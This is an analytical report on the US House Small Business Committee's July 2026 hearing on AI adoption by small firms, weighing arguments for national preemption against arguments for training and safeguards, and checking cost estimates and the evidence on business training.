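# The House Small Business Committee's July 2026 hearing on AI adoption

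## The hearing and the committee that held it

On Tuesday, 14 July 2026, the US House Committee on Small Business held a hearing titled "AI on Main Street ...". "Main Street" is American shorthand for local shops and firms, as opposed to Wall Street. The chairman, Roger Williams, a Republican from Texas, had called the hearing a week earlier. The committee's *Notice of Hearing* (2026) set it for 10 a.m. in room 2360 of the Rayburn House Office Building. Nydia Velázquez, a Democrat from New York, is the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

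Members of both parties wanted small businesses to use AI, but they disagreed about what the government should do. Republicans prioritized removing obstacles, while Democrats wanted more training for owners and more protection against faulty output and the misuse of data.

### The businesses and the agency that serves them

In most federal statistics, a small business is any firm with fewer than 500 employees, which includes both a house painter who works alone and a manufacturer with 400 employees. John Arensmeyer (2026), who runs the advocacy group Small Business Majority, gave the committee a total of 36 million in *Written Statement for the Record* two weeks before the AI hearing. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, the usual source of official figures, counts about 36.2 million small businesses, which make up 99.9% of all US businesses and employ 45.9% of private-sector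 workers.

Most of the 36 million small businesses cited in the speeches have no staff other than the owner. Statisticians call these nonemployer firms, and call businesses with paid staff employer firms. The distinction matters for almost every percentage that members and witnesses quoted. Findings about hiring usually cover only the minority of firms with a payroll, and surveys that leave out one-person businesses describe a much smaller population than the full 36 million.

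The hearing was mostly about generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. ChatGPT is the best-known example. A shop owner might use it to draft an advertisement, answer a routine customer email or summarize a supplier's contract in one page. These uses appeal to firms without a technical department largely because they don't require one.

Congress created the Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency, in 1953 to help these firms. It guarantees part of the loans that banks make to small businesses, which makes banks more willing to lend, and it pays for advice to owners. Much of that advice comes through Small Business Development Centers (SBDCs), a network of nearly 1,000 local offices. Universities, colleges and state agencies host the centers and share the cost with the SBA. Owners can get free help there with a loan application or a business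 plan.

The SBDCs come up often in the debate over AI because they already exist in every state, so Congress can have them teach AI without setting up a new agency. In November 2025, 3C, an advocacy group for small firms that use digital tools, backed a bill to do that (3C, 2025). Its director, Rob Retzlaff, said owners had been asking for "clear, practical AI guidance".

### What the committee can and cannot do

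House rules give the Small Business Committee authority over federal assistance to small firms and over their share of government contracts. In practice, its members write bills about the SBA and question the people who run it, and they did both within a year of the AI hearing. On 18 November 2025 the committee met to mark up a batch of bills, which means debating them, offering amendments and voting on whether to send them to the full House. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Markup of H.R. 5763, Main Street Parity Act* lists two bills on AI training and guidance for owners, the AI for Mainstreet Act and the AI-WISE Act. On 15 July 2026, the day after the AI hearing, Williams called another session on the SBA's Office of Entrepreneurial Development, which manages the SBDC program (House Committee on Small Business, *Notice of Hearing*, 2026).

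The people at the hearing knew the subject. A membership list that the House Committee on Small Business printed during this Congress has 15 Republicans and 12 Democrats. They include all five members whom Legis1, a news and data service that follows Congress, credits with sponsoring the three AI bills that had passed the House by July: Republicans Mark Alford, Troy Downing and Brad Finstad, and Democrats Hillary Scholten and George Latimer. Each bill had a sponsor from each party. This partly explains why nobody at the hearing needed persuading that AI was worth having.

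The committee has much less say over AI itself. A national privacy law, or a federal statute that displaced state AI laws, would go mainly through other committees, above all Energy and Commerce, which handles interstate commerce and consumer protection. On 30 June, Marty Durbin, senior vice president for policy at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, gave written testimony to an Energy and Commerce subcommittee on the cost of differing state rules, according to TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and privacy rules may slow small business AI adoption*. The Chamber is a large business lobby whose surveys supplied several of the numbers at the Small Business hearing. The House Science Committee had been working on the labeling of AI-generated content and on data centers.

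The Small Business Committee can write a bill that authorizes a training program, but the Appropriations Committee decides how much the SBA gets to spend. Appropriators questioned the SBA's administrator, Kelly Loeffler, the same day. Joyce (2026), in *Joyce Remarks at Oversight Hearing on Small Business Administration*, noted that the administration was proposing a $172 million rural fund while Congress continued to fund separate award programs. If a witness asked the Small Business Committee for a national privacy standard or more money for SBDCs, its members could argue for the request among their colleagues and vote for it on the floor, but the committee could not grant it on its own.

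A hearing produces a record, not a law or a vote. Witnesses submit written testimony and summarize it aloud, usually in five minutes. Members then question them, usually for five minutes each, with the parties taking turns. The record consists of the written testimony, a video, eventually a printed transcript, and whatever outside groups choose to add. ACT (2026), an association of small and medium-sized technology companies, sent Williams and Velázquez its statement for the record on 21 July, a week after the hearing. Members can draw on the record when they draft or defend bills. A hearing is a poor way to settle facts, because a member with five minutes has little chance to ask how a survey defined its terms.

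### The witnesses

Published coverage identifies two witnesses, Jordan Crenshaw and France Hoang. There were probably others, since the House Committee on Small Business (2026) listed four witnesses for its 3 June hearing. Williams named no witnesses in his notice, and the rest of the panel remains unidentified. The full opening statements are also missing. The majority party normally chooses most of a panel and the minority at least one, but it is unclear which party invited Crenshaw or Hoang.

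Crenshaw is a senior vice president at the Chamber's Technology Engagement Center, which handles technology policy. In a statement for a hearing on 1 July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) said that members of its Small Business Council "regularly appear before this Committee". One of them, Philip Freeman, founder of Murphy's Naturals and The Loading Dock, testified at that hearing. With Crenshaw's appearance, the Chamber was represented at two of the committee's hearings in two weeks.

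Hoang is the founder and chief executive of BoodleBox, which sells schools and businesses a shared workspace with access to the major AI models. BoodleBox (2026) reported more than 120,000 users in over 1,300 schools and enterprises. Hoang told the committee that he was evacuated from Vietnam as a child in 1975, attended West Point and served in the Army's Special Forces in Afghanistan before starting several companies. He gave examples of AI use from Detroit, where the University of Michigan runs a program that gives business owners access to AI tools and a human coach, according to the Detroit Neighborhood Entrepreneurs Project's *DNEP Featured in Congressional Testimony before House Small Business Committee*.

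Both men spoke from experience, and both had something to gain. The Chamber's members would like a single set of national rules, and BoodleBox would like more organizations to train people on AI. The House's chief administrative officer has also approved BoodleBox's product for use by congressional staff. These interests don't make the testimony wrong, but BoodleBox chose which of Hoang's remarks to include in its press release.

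### Who said what

No minute-by-minute account of the session has appeared, but its main exchanges are clear enough. ASBN's *Congress examines AI's impact on small business growth* quotes Williams as saying that AI was "no longer something reserved for big tech companies and Fortune 500 boardrooms". He said that nearly three quarters of small businesses now use it in some form, more than triple the share three years before, and that 82% of those users had hired staff over the past year.

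Crenshaw gave a much lower figure, testifying that 58% of small businesses use generative AI. He listed reasons the others give for not using it, among them uncertainty about regulation and a shortage of trained workers. On behalf of the Chamber, he asked Congress for lighter and more uniform rules, including national rules on data privacy, and supported the two public training bills that the committee had marked up in November.

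Hoang asked the committee for three things: money for training and support at the SBDCs, protection for the data that owners put into AI tools, and care that any new rules not be so costly that only large companies could afford to follow them. A Democratic member might have made the first request, and a Republican the last.

Derek Tran, a California Democrat, asked Hoang about readiness for AI. Hoang answered that people tend to treat AI as a faster car, doing the same things more quickly, when it would be better "to rethink the roads" and ask where they want to go. A bakery, for instance, might use AI to write its weekly newsletter in ten minutes instead of an hour without considering whether a newsletter is the right way to reach customers.

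Gil Cisneros, also of California, gave the fullest account of the Democrats' worries. He brought up hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI model presents as fact, and algorithmic bias, where a system produces worse results for some groups of people than for others. He also said companies might resell, without telling anyone, the customer data that a business types into an AI tool. He wanted the SBA to lead on AI literacy, meaning owners' knowledge of what the tools can and cannot do and how to use them safely. Without it, he warned, firms with money and advisers would pull further ahead of firms that lack them. Cisneros had taken the ranking member's place at the 3 June hearing, and according to Legis1, he rather than Velázquez presented the Democratic case in July. On the day of the July hearing, Velázquez introduced a bill on oversight of the SBA's main loan program, according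 to the House Small Business Committee Democrats.

Williams and his Republican colleagues replied that businesses were already adopting AI quickly, so Congress should remove barriers rather than add compliance requirements. Legis1 treats this disagreement as the hearing's dividing line, which seems a fair description of each party's emphasis, though the parties did not divide cleanly. Kimberlyn King-Hinds, the Republican delegate from the Northern Mariana Islands, asked what investments Congress should make to prepare workers for AI. Her office's *Preparing CNMI Small Businesses for the Future of AI* (2026) lists other themes of the hearing, including why some businesses use AI regularly while others never get past trying it, which is at least as much a question about know-how as about regulation.

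### Whether it was the first of its kind

Before the hearing, Legis1 called it the first formal examination of AI's effects on small enterprises specifically. That claim is hard to defend if it refers to Congress as a whole, because Dan Grech, founder of the business-training company BizHack, had testified on the subject in December 2023. The committee itself had also marked up two AI bills eight months before the hearing.

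Other committees had already discussed AI and small businesses. On 15 April 2026, Ryan Mackenzie told the House's Workforce Protections Subcommittee that small businesses "are at the center of this technological transformation" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Ryan Mackenzie*, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee (2026) included support for small businesses among the announced themes of its AI hearing on 11 June. Durbin testified to the Energy and Commerce Committee at the end of that month.

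A narrower version of the claim may be right, because the July session may well have been the first in this Congress that a full committee devoted solely to AI in small businesses. Those three 2026 hearings covered small firms along with other subjects, including the effects of AI on workers, consumer protection, competition with China, robotics and quantum computing. A markup is a meeting to amend and vote on bills, without a panel of witnesses. The House Committee on Small Business had held entire hearings earlier in the year on franchising, vocational education, threats from China, tax cuts and gig work.

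### Lobbying before the hearing

Legis1 lists four companies with an interest in the subject that had lobbied in Washington before the hearing. Upwork, an online marketplace for freelance work, filed four lobbying disclosures in a year on AI training for workers and the promotion of small business. Intuit, which sells accounting and tax software to millions of small firms, reported spending more than $1 million on lobbying since early 2025, on subjects including the benefits of AI. Two smaller AI companies, Doppel and Arqaios, disclosed lobbying on federal AI standards and their implications for startups.

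The figures do not quite show the rise in activity that Legis1 describes. US law requires lobbyists to report every quarter, so a single continuing lobbying operation files four reports a year. The reports also list each client's issues under one total without dividing the money among them, so nobody can tell how much of Intuit's million went to AI and how much to taxes, on which the company has lobbied for many years. The disclosures establish that the firms wanted to be heard on AI policy, but they do not connect any of the four firms to the hearing. Neither of the two known witnesses works for one of them.

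The Chamber's part is easier to see because it provided a witness. By mid-August it had also hosted Sam Liccardo, a California congressman who is not on the committee's membership list, for a discussion of AI with small businesses in San Jose. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber, San Jose Chamber Host Representative Liccardo for Roundtable* (2026) describes the event.

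## The case for removing barriers and setting one national rule

Williams, Crenshaw and the technology association ACT each made part of the same argument. Small firms are adopting AI quickly because it does work they could not afford to hire anyone for. Complying with a law costs a small firm more per worker than it costs a large one, and a firm that does business in several states may have several laws to comply with. Congress should therefore set a single, light national standard.

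The two organizations represent different businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which describes itself as the world's largest business organization, represents both big corporations and local shops. ACT's members write software or make connected devices, so they sell AI products as well as use them. News coverage left out two of the four witnesses. The House Committee on Small Business lists them in its archive as Anthony Qaiyum, president of Merz Apothecary, and Chike Aguh, head of innovation and strategy at the Kapor Center.

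### Work that a small firm could not hire for

In a statement that ASBN quotes, Williams said small businesses are catching up with big corporations "faster than in any prior wave of innovation", and he gave that speed as his reason for wanting barriers removed. He also said the committee and the SBA would keep expanding their educational material about AI for owners.

Fast adoption doesn't support this view well, though. If most small firms have adopted AI under the current rules, those rules can't be stopping many of them. Supporters could answer that the worst costs are still to come, since many of the state measures that worry business groups are recent or still only bills.

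The case for AI itself is that it can do work for which small firms can't hire specialists. The owner of a five-person company may handle marketing, bookkeeping and purchasing after closing time, while a company with 1,000 employees has staff for each. Crenshaw told the committee about a skincare entrepreneur in California's Coachella Valley who used generative AI to cut sourcing costs without raising prices, according to a bulletin from the Sarpy Chamber, a local business group. Two former senators, Democrat Kent Conrad and Republican Saxby Chambliss, made the same point in the Washington Examiner's *AI is fueling Main Street growth. Policymakers should keep up* (2026), using the hypothetical example of a North Dakota mechanic whose AI answers calls after hours, books appointments and writes invoices. Both advise the American Edge Project, an advocacy group.

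The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026) describes how owners who lobbied Congress in October use AI. Traci Tapani, co-president of Wyoming Machine, used it to turn a scan of a seven-year-old shipping document into an editable spreadsheet in about a minute, when retyping it would have taken roughly an hour. She called the result a "strong first draft", which implies that someone still had to check it. At PolyScience, AI searches the top engineers' emails so that other staff can give customers technical help while the engineers work on new products. The Chamber chose these stories and nobody audited the savings, but they are modest and easy to believe.

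### Why the same rule costs a small firm more

Six weeks before the AI hearing, Williams said that for small firms, "every dollar spent on compliance is a dollar not spent on ..." (House Committee on Small Business, 2026). The remark comes from a 3 June hearing on military suppliers, so he was talking about procurement rules. The same reasoning applies to AI because much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed. A lawyer charges about the same to explain it to a small client as to a large one.

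In a hypothetical example, two companies buy the same software for sorting job applications, and a new law requires each to have a lawyer review the tool and write a policy on its use. The lawyer charges each company $12,000, which is $1,200 per employee at a company with 10 employees and $12 at one with 1,000. If both companies hire in five states with different laws, and each state after the first adds $4,000 of legal work, each company's bill rises to $28,000, or $2,800 per employee at the small company and $28 at the large one. A single national rule would bring each bill back to $12,000.

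The example makes the argument look stronger than it is. A company with 1,000 employees probably uses more AI tools in more places, which would raise its costs. Legislators can also exempt small firms or put the duty on the software's seller, in which case small firms may pay little or nothing. Few companies with 10 employees hire in five states, and a bakery whose customers all live in one town mostly has to follow one state's law.

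Figures on what compliance costs small businesses that use AI are scarce. Zach Helzer, writing for the Chamber, cites an EU impact assessment that estimated a small firm's initial compliance cost at €300,000 to €400,000, plus about €29,000 a year for each system. Helzer notes that those figures apply to firms developing "high-risk" AI systems, so they don't measure the cost to a business that only uses AI, such as a florist who drafts posts with ChatGPT.

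In testimony for a national privacy law, Ashli Watts gave a broader estimate that differing state privacy laws could cost the economy $1 trillion over ten years, including $200 billion for small businesses (Watts, 2026). The numbers come from a January 2022 report by ITIF, a technology think tank, and concern privacy laws rather than AI laws. Spread evenly over 36 million small businesses, $200 billion comes to about $550 a year each. The real burden would vary widely, from nothing for many local firms to a great deal for some online sellers.

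In an autumn op-ed in *The Hill*, which the House Committee on Small Business reprinted, Williams described a skincare company in Texas, his own state, that was threatened with a lawsuit under a California wiretapping statute. The case illustrates how one state's law can reach a small firm in another. However, a federal standard for AI might well leave the statute in place because it concerns wiretapping.

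### What the Chamber wants from Congress

Business groups call the mix of state laws a patchwork. They propose preemption, in which a federal law displaces state law on the same matter. ACT told the committee that state legislators had introduced more than 1,100 AI-related bills in 2025. Most bills never become law, so the count reflects firms' fears better than their legal obligations.

The Trump administration had already replaced the Biden administration's approach to AI with an executive order and an AI Action Plan, according to Legis1. That left state rules as the main target. In December 2025 the president signed another order, aimed at state AI laws. Crenshaw welcomed it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025), but said Congress must act to make the policy permanent. A later president can revoke an executive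 order much more easily than a statute. In March 2026 the Chamber also praised the White House's proposal for a national framework in *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (2026).

By July, Crenshaw was repeating a request the Chamber had been making for months. The privacy bill he meant was the SECURE Data Act. His colleague Tom Sullivan has described the AI rules the Chamber would accept as "risk-based and gap-filling", meaning that they should address real harms that existing law misses and otherwise leave businesses alone.

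Crenshaw also gave a constitutional reason. The commerce clause gives Congress power over trade among the states, and Crenshaw wrote in *It's time to pass the SECURE Data Act* that "National commerce needs national rules". In the Chamber's June testimony, Durbin (2026) said the bill follows an approach that more than 23 states have adopted with support from both parties. He rightly offered this as proof of consensus. It also suggests that state privacy laws have much in common, which makes the usual complaint about 50 different sets of rules sound overstated.

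### ACT's other requests

In its letter of 21 July, ACT repeats the Chamber's main demand and adds several that matter mostly to companies building technology. It asks federal agencies to apply existing law before writing new rules, and to follow the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) risk management framework, a method for finding and reducing the risks of an AI system. ACT also wants the law to specify who is responsible for what, so that a small developer isn't held responsible for a model another company trained.

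ACT wants faster merger reviews, and wants agencies to intervene only when they have evidence of harm to competition. Founders of small technology companies usually cash out by selling to a larger company, and investors then put the proceeds into new startups. ACT puts acquisitions at more than 90% of startup exits. It says significant US merger investigations took an average of 12.3 months in 2025, up from 8.1 months between 2011 and 2016, and that the delay lowers what buyers will pay even for firms too small to have to report a sale. Large buyers would benefit from the changes at least as much as small sellers. A small firm that hopes to compete with the buyer, or that depends on it for AI tools, might prefer slower, stricter reviews.

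Although ACT wants government to hold back, two of its other requests would have the government do more. ACT asked for long-term funding of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which gives researchers data, models and computing time. The task force that planned the resource estimated that it would need $2.25 billion over six years. ACT also supports the Small AI Innovators Empowerment Act (H.R. 7968), a bill with sponsors from both parties. It would direct the Department of Commerce, working with NIST and the SBA, to study the trouble that small AI companies have in raising money, following regulations and recruiting. The study would not remove any barriers by itself. The letter also asks for AI scholarships, power lines and nuclear energy.

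### The comparison with Europe

ACT cited Europe as a warning, telling the committee that 62% of small US technology firms actively use AI, compared with half of startups in the EU and UK. It also said that delayed access to the best models costs each European firm an estimated $109,000 to $375,000 a year.

The numbers come from two online surveys that the polling company TechnoMetrica ran for ACT, covering more than 1,000 small technology firms in the EU, the UK and the United States, including both users and developers of AI. When ACT published the results in October 2025, its president, Morgan Reed, said the group had "long known" that European rules were harmful and now had data to show it, according to ACT's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*. ACT may be right, but its questions and calculations deserve a closer look because it held this view before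 commissioning the surveys.

Some of the differences are smaller than the letter suggests. In the EU and UK, 58% of developers reported that regulation had delayed a launch, compared with 44% in the United States, although most of those US developers called the delays moderate. Jones (2025) pointed out in *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* that the United States has no federal AI law comparable to the EU's. The surveys also can't separate the effects of regulation from those of other differences between the regions, such as the supply of venture capital. ACT combines the EU with the UK, where the laws it blames concern data protection and digital markets rather than AI as such.

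Other sources support parts of the complaint. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, examined 375 releases by four companies and found that AI companies have sometimes released models late in the EU and UK, or not at all. The report treats how far regulation caused the delays as a separate question. In another industry-backed survey, described in ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts*, 58% of technology founders had put off entering another EU market. Many EU rules already apply across the whole bloc, so common legislation evidently doesn't remove all the costs of expanding across borders.

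The dollar estimate is the weakest part of the comparison, because nobody measured those losses. ACT calculated them in two steps. For lost revenue, it multiplied a median revenue of $2.15 million by the 29% of firms that had lost clients, and then by an assumed loss of 5% to 10%. This gives $31,000 to $62,000. For lost savings, it started with median operating expenses of $1.75 million and a delay of 3 to 12 months, and multiplied by four fractions:

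- 85%, the share of firms that report saving money with AI
- 60%, the share that report delays
- 50%, the assumed share of savings that depend on the delayed models
- 70%, the loss that remains after firms find workarounds

The product is about 18%, and ACT counts 18% of operating expenses during the delay as lost. That comes to $78,000 to $313,000.

The formula doesn't multiply by the share of costs that AI saves. European firms that reported savings put them at a median of 8.9% of costs, or about $156,000 a year on expenses of $1.75 million. ACT's upper figure for lost savings is therefore twice what AI would have saved the firm. Multiplying by 8.9% cuts the lost savings to between $7,000 and $28,000, and the total to between about $38,000 and $90,000. That total is still 2% to 4% of the median firm's revenue, enough for an owner to notice, but it is roughly a quarter to a third of what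 ACT told Congress.

### A national rule can be strict or weak

Cisneros raised the main objections at the hearing, and those worries, about errors and resold data, are reasons to have some rules. Hoang's advice to rethink the business first, which CMOtech US also reported, requires know-how that lighter rules won't provide. But he also asked that new rules be ones small companies can afford to follow, which is almost the same as the fixed-cost argument.

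A more general reply is that a national rule can be strict or lenient. In the invented example, a strict federal law that cost each company $30,000 would be worse for both than five state laws costing $28,000. Even a mild federal law would add costs for a company in a state with no AI law. Nine days after the hearing, House members from both parties introduced a bill that would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced AI models, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Those requirements would not apply to a bakery, but they show that a federal AI law could be strict.

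ACT asks for a "single, minimally burdensome federal standard", which is two requests. The fixed cost of lawyers is a good reason to have a single standard, but how light that standard should be depends on how much harm AI does and which rules would prevent it. Some advocates of regulation accept that rules should suit small firms. Arensmeyer (2025), in *Written Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on Small Business*, told a hearing on deregulation that "well-crafted and responsible regulations" help small businesses compete.

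TechInformed reports that California's privacy agency and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, want federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. That would protect residents of the stricter states, but a firm selling nationwide would still have to check each state's additions. If Congress forbade those additions, the firm would have one rule to learn, but residents of those states would lose any protections missing from the federal law.

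## The case for training and safeguards

Hoang told the committee that lack of access to AI is no longer the main obstacle for small businesses. Anyone with a phone can open a capable chatbot, often for free. In his view, owners lack the knowledge to pick good uses for AI and to notice when it is wrong. If he is right, a single national law will help less than the Chamber expects.

### Access and AI literacy

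Hoang divides AI literacy into knowledge of one's own field, skill with the tools, and human abilities such as judgment. For example, a roofer who uses AI to draft an estimate can see that it leaves out the cost of hauling away the old shingles because he knows roofing. Skill with the tool means giving it the roof's measurements and his own prices instead of relying on numbers it generates. He needs judgment to decide whether to offer a discount if the estimate is correct but the customer still hesitates.

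This description of the problem is encouraging, since an experienced roofer already knows roofs and customers, and a short course can cover the tools. It works less well outside the owner's trade. The same roofer may ask about payroll tax or the terms of a lease, where he can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Small firms also most want AI for these jobs, because they can't afford a specialist.

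Not everyone agrees that access is no longer a problem. In the House debate of 20 January on one of the training bills, Williams said AI "remains out of reach" for many small businesses because they lack staff, expertise or capital, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The shortages of staff and expertise fit Hoang's account, but a shortage of capital is a problem of access. Some owners also lack the equipment. The notice for a Detroit workshop, Jefferson East, Inc.'s *AI Show & Tell Workshop for Small Businesses & Entrepreneurs* (2025), begins "No computer? No problem!"

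An owner can easily get a chatbot to write a newsletter, but learning when to trust its summary of a supplier's contract takes longer, and the owner may not find out about a mistake until it costs money. Some people doubt that AI skills are hard to acquire. Christopher Turner, a Google executive, told owners at a 2025 forum that they would "figure it out relatively easily" if they played with the tools, as quoted in the Detroit Regional Chamber's *Entrepreneurs Find Inspiration at the 2025 Small Business Forum*. But he was there to announce a training program, so he presumably thought owners needed more than experimentation.

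### Hoang's three requests

Hoang told the committee, "First, fund the roads, not just the cars," according to BoodleBox. The cars are AI tools, and the roads are the training and support that SBDCs could provide. He had used the same image with Tran, but there the roads were a firm's own way of working. The two meanings fit together, since an adviser who knows the business can ask why it does something before showing the owner how to do it faster.

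His second request was to protect small-business data, so that no owner fears "that using AI means giving their work away". A caterer might hesitate to paste recipes and price lists into a chatbot if a competitor could benefit from them later. Hoang presented data protection as a way to get more businesses to use AI, while business groups often discuss privacy rules as a cost.

Third, he asked Congress to make sure that rules "meant to do good, do not wall out the small". Crenshaw shares that worry, but it is slightly at odds with the request about data, because small businesses would have to comply with a data protection law too, unless Congress puts the duty on the companies that sell AI.

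Those sellers include Hoang's own company, BoodleBox, and all three requests suit it. SBDCs that teach AI need software to teach with, and BoodleBox advertises its product as private by design. In August 2025 the company counted more than 10,000 educators and students at over 900 colleges and universities. By the time of the hearing it gave a total about twelve times as large, though that figure included professionals. Public money for training could bring it more customers. Hoang would therefore have reason to say that access is solved and coaching is scarce even if that were only half true, so the Detroit example he offered as evidence should be checked carefully.

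### What the Detroit project did

The University of Michigan started the Detroit Neighborhood Entrepreneurs Project in 2016 as a clinic where supervised students from several fields advise local businesses for free. An owner might get help with a lease from a law student and with bookkeeping from a business student, and can come back after the semester ends. The project serves about 350 businesses a year and has helped nearly 1,700 in all, according to Michigan News' *U-M’s Detroit Neighborhood Entrepreneurs Project leans into AI to support small businesses*. About 90% of the businesses are minority-owned.

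AI training came later and began with a university grant, which paid for trial workshops with four community partners. Christie Baer, the project's managing director, called the grant "the seed funding we needed to learn how to teach AI skills". BoodleBox then became a corporate sponsor and donated 120 licenses. In the launch announcement, *University of Michigan’s DNEP and BoodleBox Partner to Bring AI Tools* (2025), the Detroit Neighborhood Entrepreneurs Project promised hands-on experience for 120 businesses, including salons, restaurants, shops and construction companies. However, Michigan News reports that the donated licenses also went to student advisers and community partners, so the number of businesses that got one may be well below 120.

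The first workshop, on 8 September 2025, lasted three hours. Participants brought laptops and voted on what they wanted to see, and entrepreneurs who used AI every day gave live demonstrations. The instructors worked with the group to write prompts (the instructions a user types into an AI tool) from the owners' own questions, rather than handing out ready-made ones. They emailed a summary afterward. The instructors included a law student, the founder of a digital services firm and the marketing director of a nonprofit. Everyone received a free six-month BoodleBox license, according to the Detroit Neighborhood Entrepreneurs Project's *AI Show & Tell for Small Businesses* (2025). The organizers repeated the workshop at other sites, once in Spanish and once for contractors and other tradespeople.

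Coaching continued after the workshop. The project had trained three self-taught residents of Detroit neighborhoods as technology consultants, and owners could go to consultants like these for individual help. Baer said the software also comments on each prompt, explains how to improve it, and suggests another AI agent when one can't answer a question.

Baer also praised the software for complying with FERPA and HIPAA, the federal laws on student records and health information. Compliance matters to a university or a clinic, but less to a salon, since neither law covers an ordinary customer list.

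The project has since begun making its own tools. Habib Saad, then a Michigan law student, built Bambini, a chatbot that answers legal and regulatory questions for daycares and preschools. Another tool, still in preparation when Michigan News described it, will let owners enter their financial data and get an explanation of it. Baer said many owners want to know how to pay themselves the same amount every month, which isn't easy to work out with ordinary accounting software.

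The project has reported no measured effect of the AI training. Its publicity includes two revenue figures, neither of which is credited to AI. Robyn Childers, who co-owns a yoga and wellness center, said students' research on her customers led to a strategy that raised revenue by 30% within ten months. Her remark appears in the announcement of the AI partnership, before the workshops had started. DaNita Weddle, whose company The LuvGluv makes leather gloves with interchangeable charms, had sales of about $20,000 in 2025, up 13%, or roughly $2,300, from the year before. She credited the students with market research and an inventory system that saved hours of work, and did not mention AI.

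Nobody knows what either business would have earned without help. Owners who give up an afternoon for a workshop are probably more energetic than those who don't, so even a before-and-after comparison would overstate the training's benefit. Places were limited, and if more owners had applied than could attend, the organizers could have chosen attendees by lottery and compared them with the other applicants a year later. Giving some owners only the license and others the license plus a consultant would have tested Hoang's central claim directly.

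The Detroit example is good evidence that a university can add AI to an existing advice service without much money, though there is no evidence from it yet that the businesses earn more as a result.

### The Democrats and the unequal-access argument

Democrats started with what happens to owners who use AI badly. "If used incorrectly, AI could have disastrous consequences," Velázquez said in the January debate, and she wanted the SBA and its partners to teach owners about the pitfalls. The risks Cisneros listed at the hearing can also affect people other than the owner. Biased output can harm customers or job applicants, and resold data can expose people who never chose to use the tool. Legis1 reports that these concerns dominated the Democrats' questions.

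Some of the worry comes from a chatbot that New York City launched in 2023 to answer small businesses' questions about regulations and city services. The committee wrote to the White House budget office asking for safeguards in case federal agencies did something similar. Journalists then found that the chatbot was advising owners to break the law, and the mayor later shut it down to save money, calling it "unusable". John Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, told the story on the House floor three weeks before the hearing (Congressional Record, 2026).

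The city's chatbot is a better argument for safeguards than for training. A course can teach owners to doubt a chatbot, but most people would reasonably expect a city's own chatbot to know the city's rules. Someone needed to test it before the public used it. The same goes for Bambini, which does a similar job for a much smaller group.

The case is also relevant to Cisneros's warning about unequal knowledge of AI. A restaurant group with a lawyer can check what a chatbot says about tips or leases, but the owner of a single restaurant may be using the chatbot because they have no lawyer, and so is more likely to act on a wrong answer.

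The cost of learning to use AI adds to the gap for the same reason that the cost of complying with complicated rules does. Much of it is fixed, so small firms pay more per employee. In a hypothetical example, a company with 1,000 employees pays a specialist $120,000 a year, or $120 per employee, to test AI tools and write instructions for the staff. The owner of a firm with five employees spends 40 hours on the same questions. At $50 an hour, her time costs $2,000, or $400 per employee, and she still knows less than the specialist. A public adviser who has already tested the tools can spread the cost over hundreds of firms.

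Rep. King-Hinds, a Republican, was concerned with workers as well as owners. Her office describes AI adoption as "an inevitable factor" in the success of small businesses in the Northern Mariana Islands and everywhere else. A long-standing economic argument supports public funding for some AI training. If a shop teaches its bookkeeper to use AI well, a bigger employer can hire her away at a higher wage, and the shop loses what it spent. Small employers who expect this will train too little, even though the skills would be useful to the local economy wherever she worked.

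### Agreement on training

The parties hold similar views on training itself. Mark Alford, a Missouri Republican who sponsored one of the bills, sounded much like Cisneros when he warned in January that small firms could be "left behind by larger competitors with bigger budgets and in-house tech teams". Alford also wanted owners to learn to use AI "securely, safely, ethically, and effectively", and Williams urged the House to pass the bill.

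Crenshaw, who supports the training bills, told the committee that roughly one in five of the small businesses that haven't adopted generative AI say they can't find workers trained to use it, according to ASBN. The Chamber and its foundation are also partners in Small Business B(AI)sics, the program that Turner announced, as Swanek reported for the Chamber. The courses are free, and Google's charitable arm supports them. The program aims to reach 40,000 owners in three years, or about one for every 900 of the country's 36 million small businesses.

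Public training and affordable rules have also been proposed together before. In *Testimony to the House Committee on Small Business*, Grech (2023) recommended "World-Class Training Funded by the Federal Government" and a say for small businesses when Congress regulates generative AI. Grech sold marketing training, so like Hoang, he was recommending something close to his own line of work.

The disagreement is over whether training is enough. A Republican can support a course on AI's limits and still oppose a law on what sellers may do with customers' data. Cisneros sees the course partly as a response to the lack of such protections. An owner can learn not to paste a customer list into a chatbot, but a course can't teach her what a company does with the list unless the company has to disclose it.

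### Whether training and advice work

Both parties favor training, so nobody at the hearing had much reason to ask whether it works. Researchers have tested business training many times, though mostly without AI, and have found smaller benefits than the speakers suggested.

The closest American test is Project GATE, which the Department of Labor and the SBA sponsored in the 2000s. It offered free training to a randomly chosen half of more than 4,000 people who wanted to start or improve a business, and SBDCs were among the providers. *Behind the GATE Experiment* (Fairlie, Karlan and Zinman 2015) found that the offer raised business ownership in the short run but had no lasting or broader effect. It also did little for the people one would most expect to benefit, such as those with poor access to credit or those likely to face discrimination. Some people in the comparison group found training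 elsewhere, so the trial measured the value of extra free help rather than the value of training compared with none. The result still gives reason to doubt that SBDC courses would close the gap Cisneros described.

Studies from poorer countries have had somewhat more encouraging results. David McKenzie, an economist at the World Bank, pooled randomized trials of small-business training in a 2021 review and estimated that training raises sales and profits by 5% to 10% on average. Most of the early trials had been too small to detect an effect of that size. A trial with 120 Detroit businesses would almost certainly be too small as well, because their revenue can easily change by more than that in an ordinary year.

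More intensive help has sometimes had much larger effects. *The Impact of Consulting Services on Small and Medium Enterprises* (Bruhn, Karlan and Schoar, 2018) followed 432 Mexican firms, some of which were chosen by lot for a year of subsidized management consulting. Five years later, the firms that had been offered consulting employed about 50% more people than the others. But a year with a consultant costs far more than an afternoon workshop, and many of these firms were larger than a typical Detroit salon.

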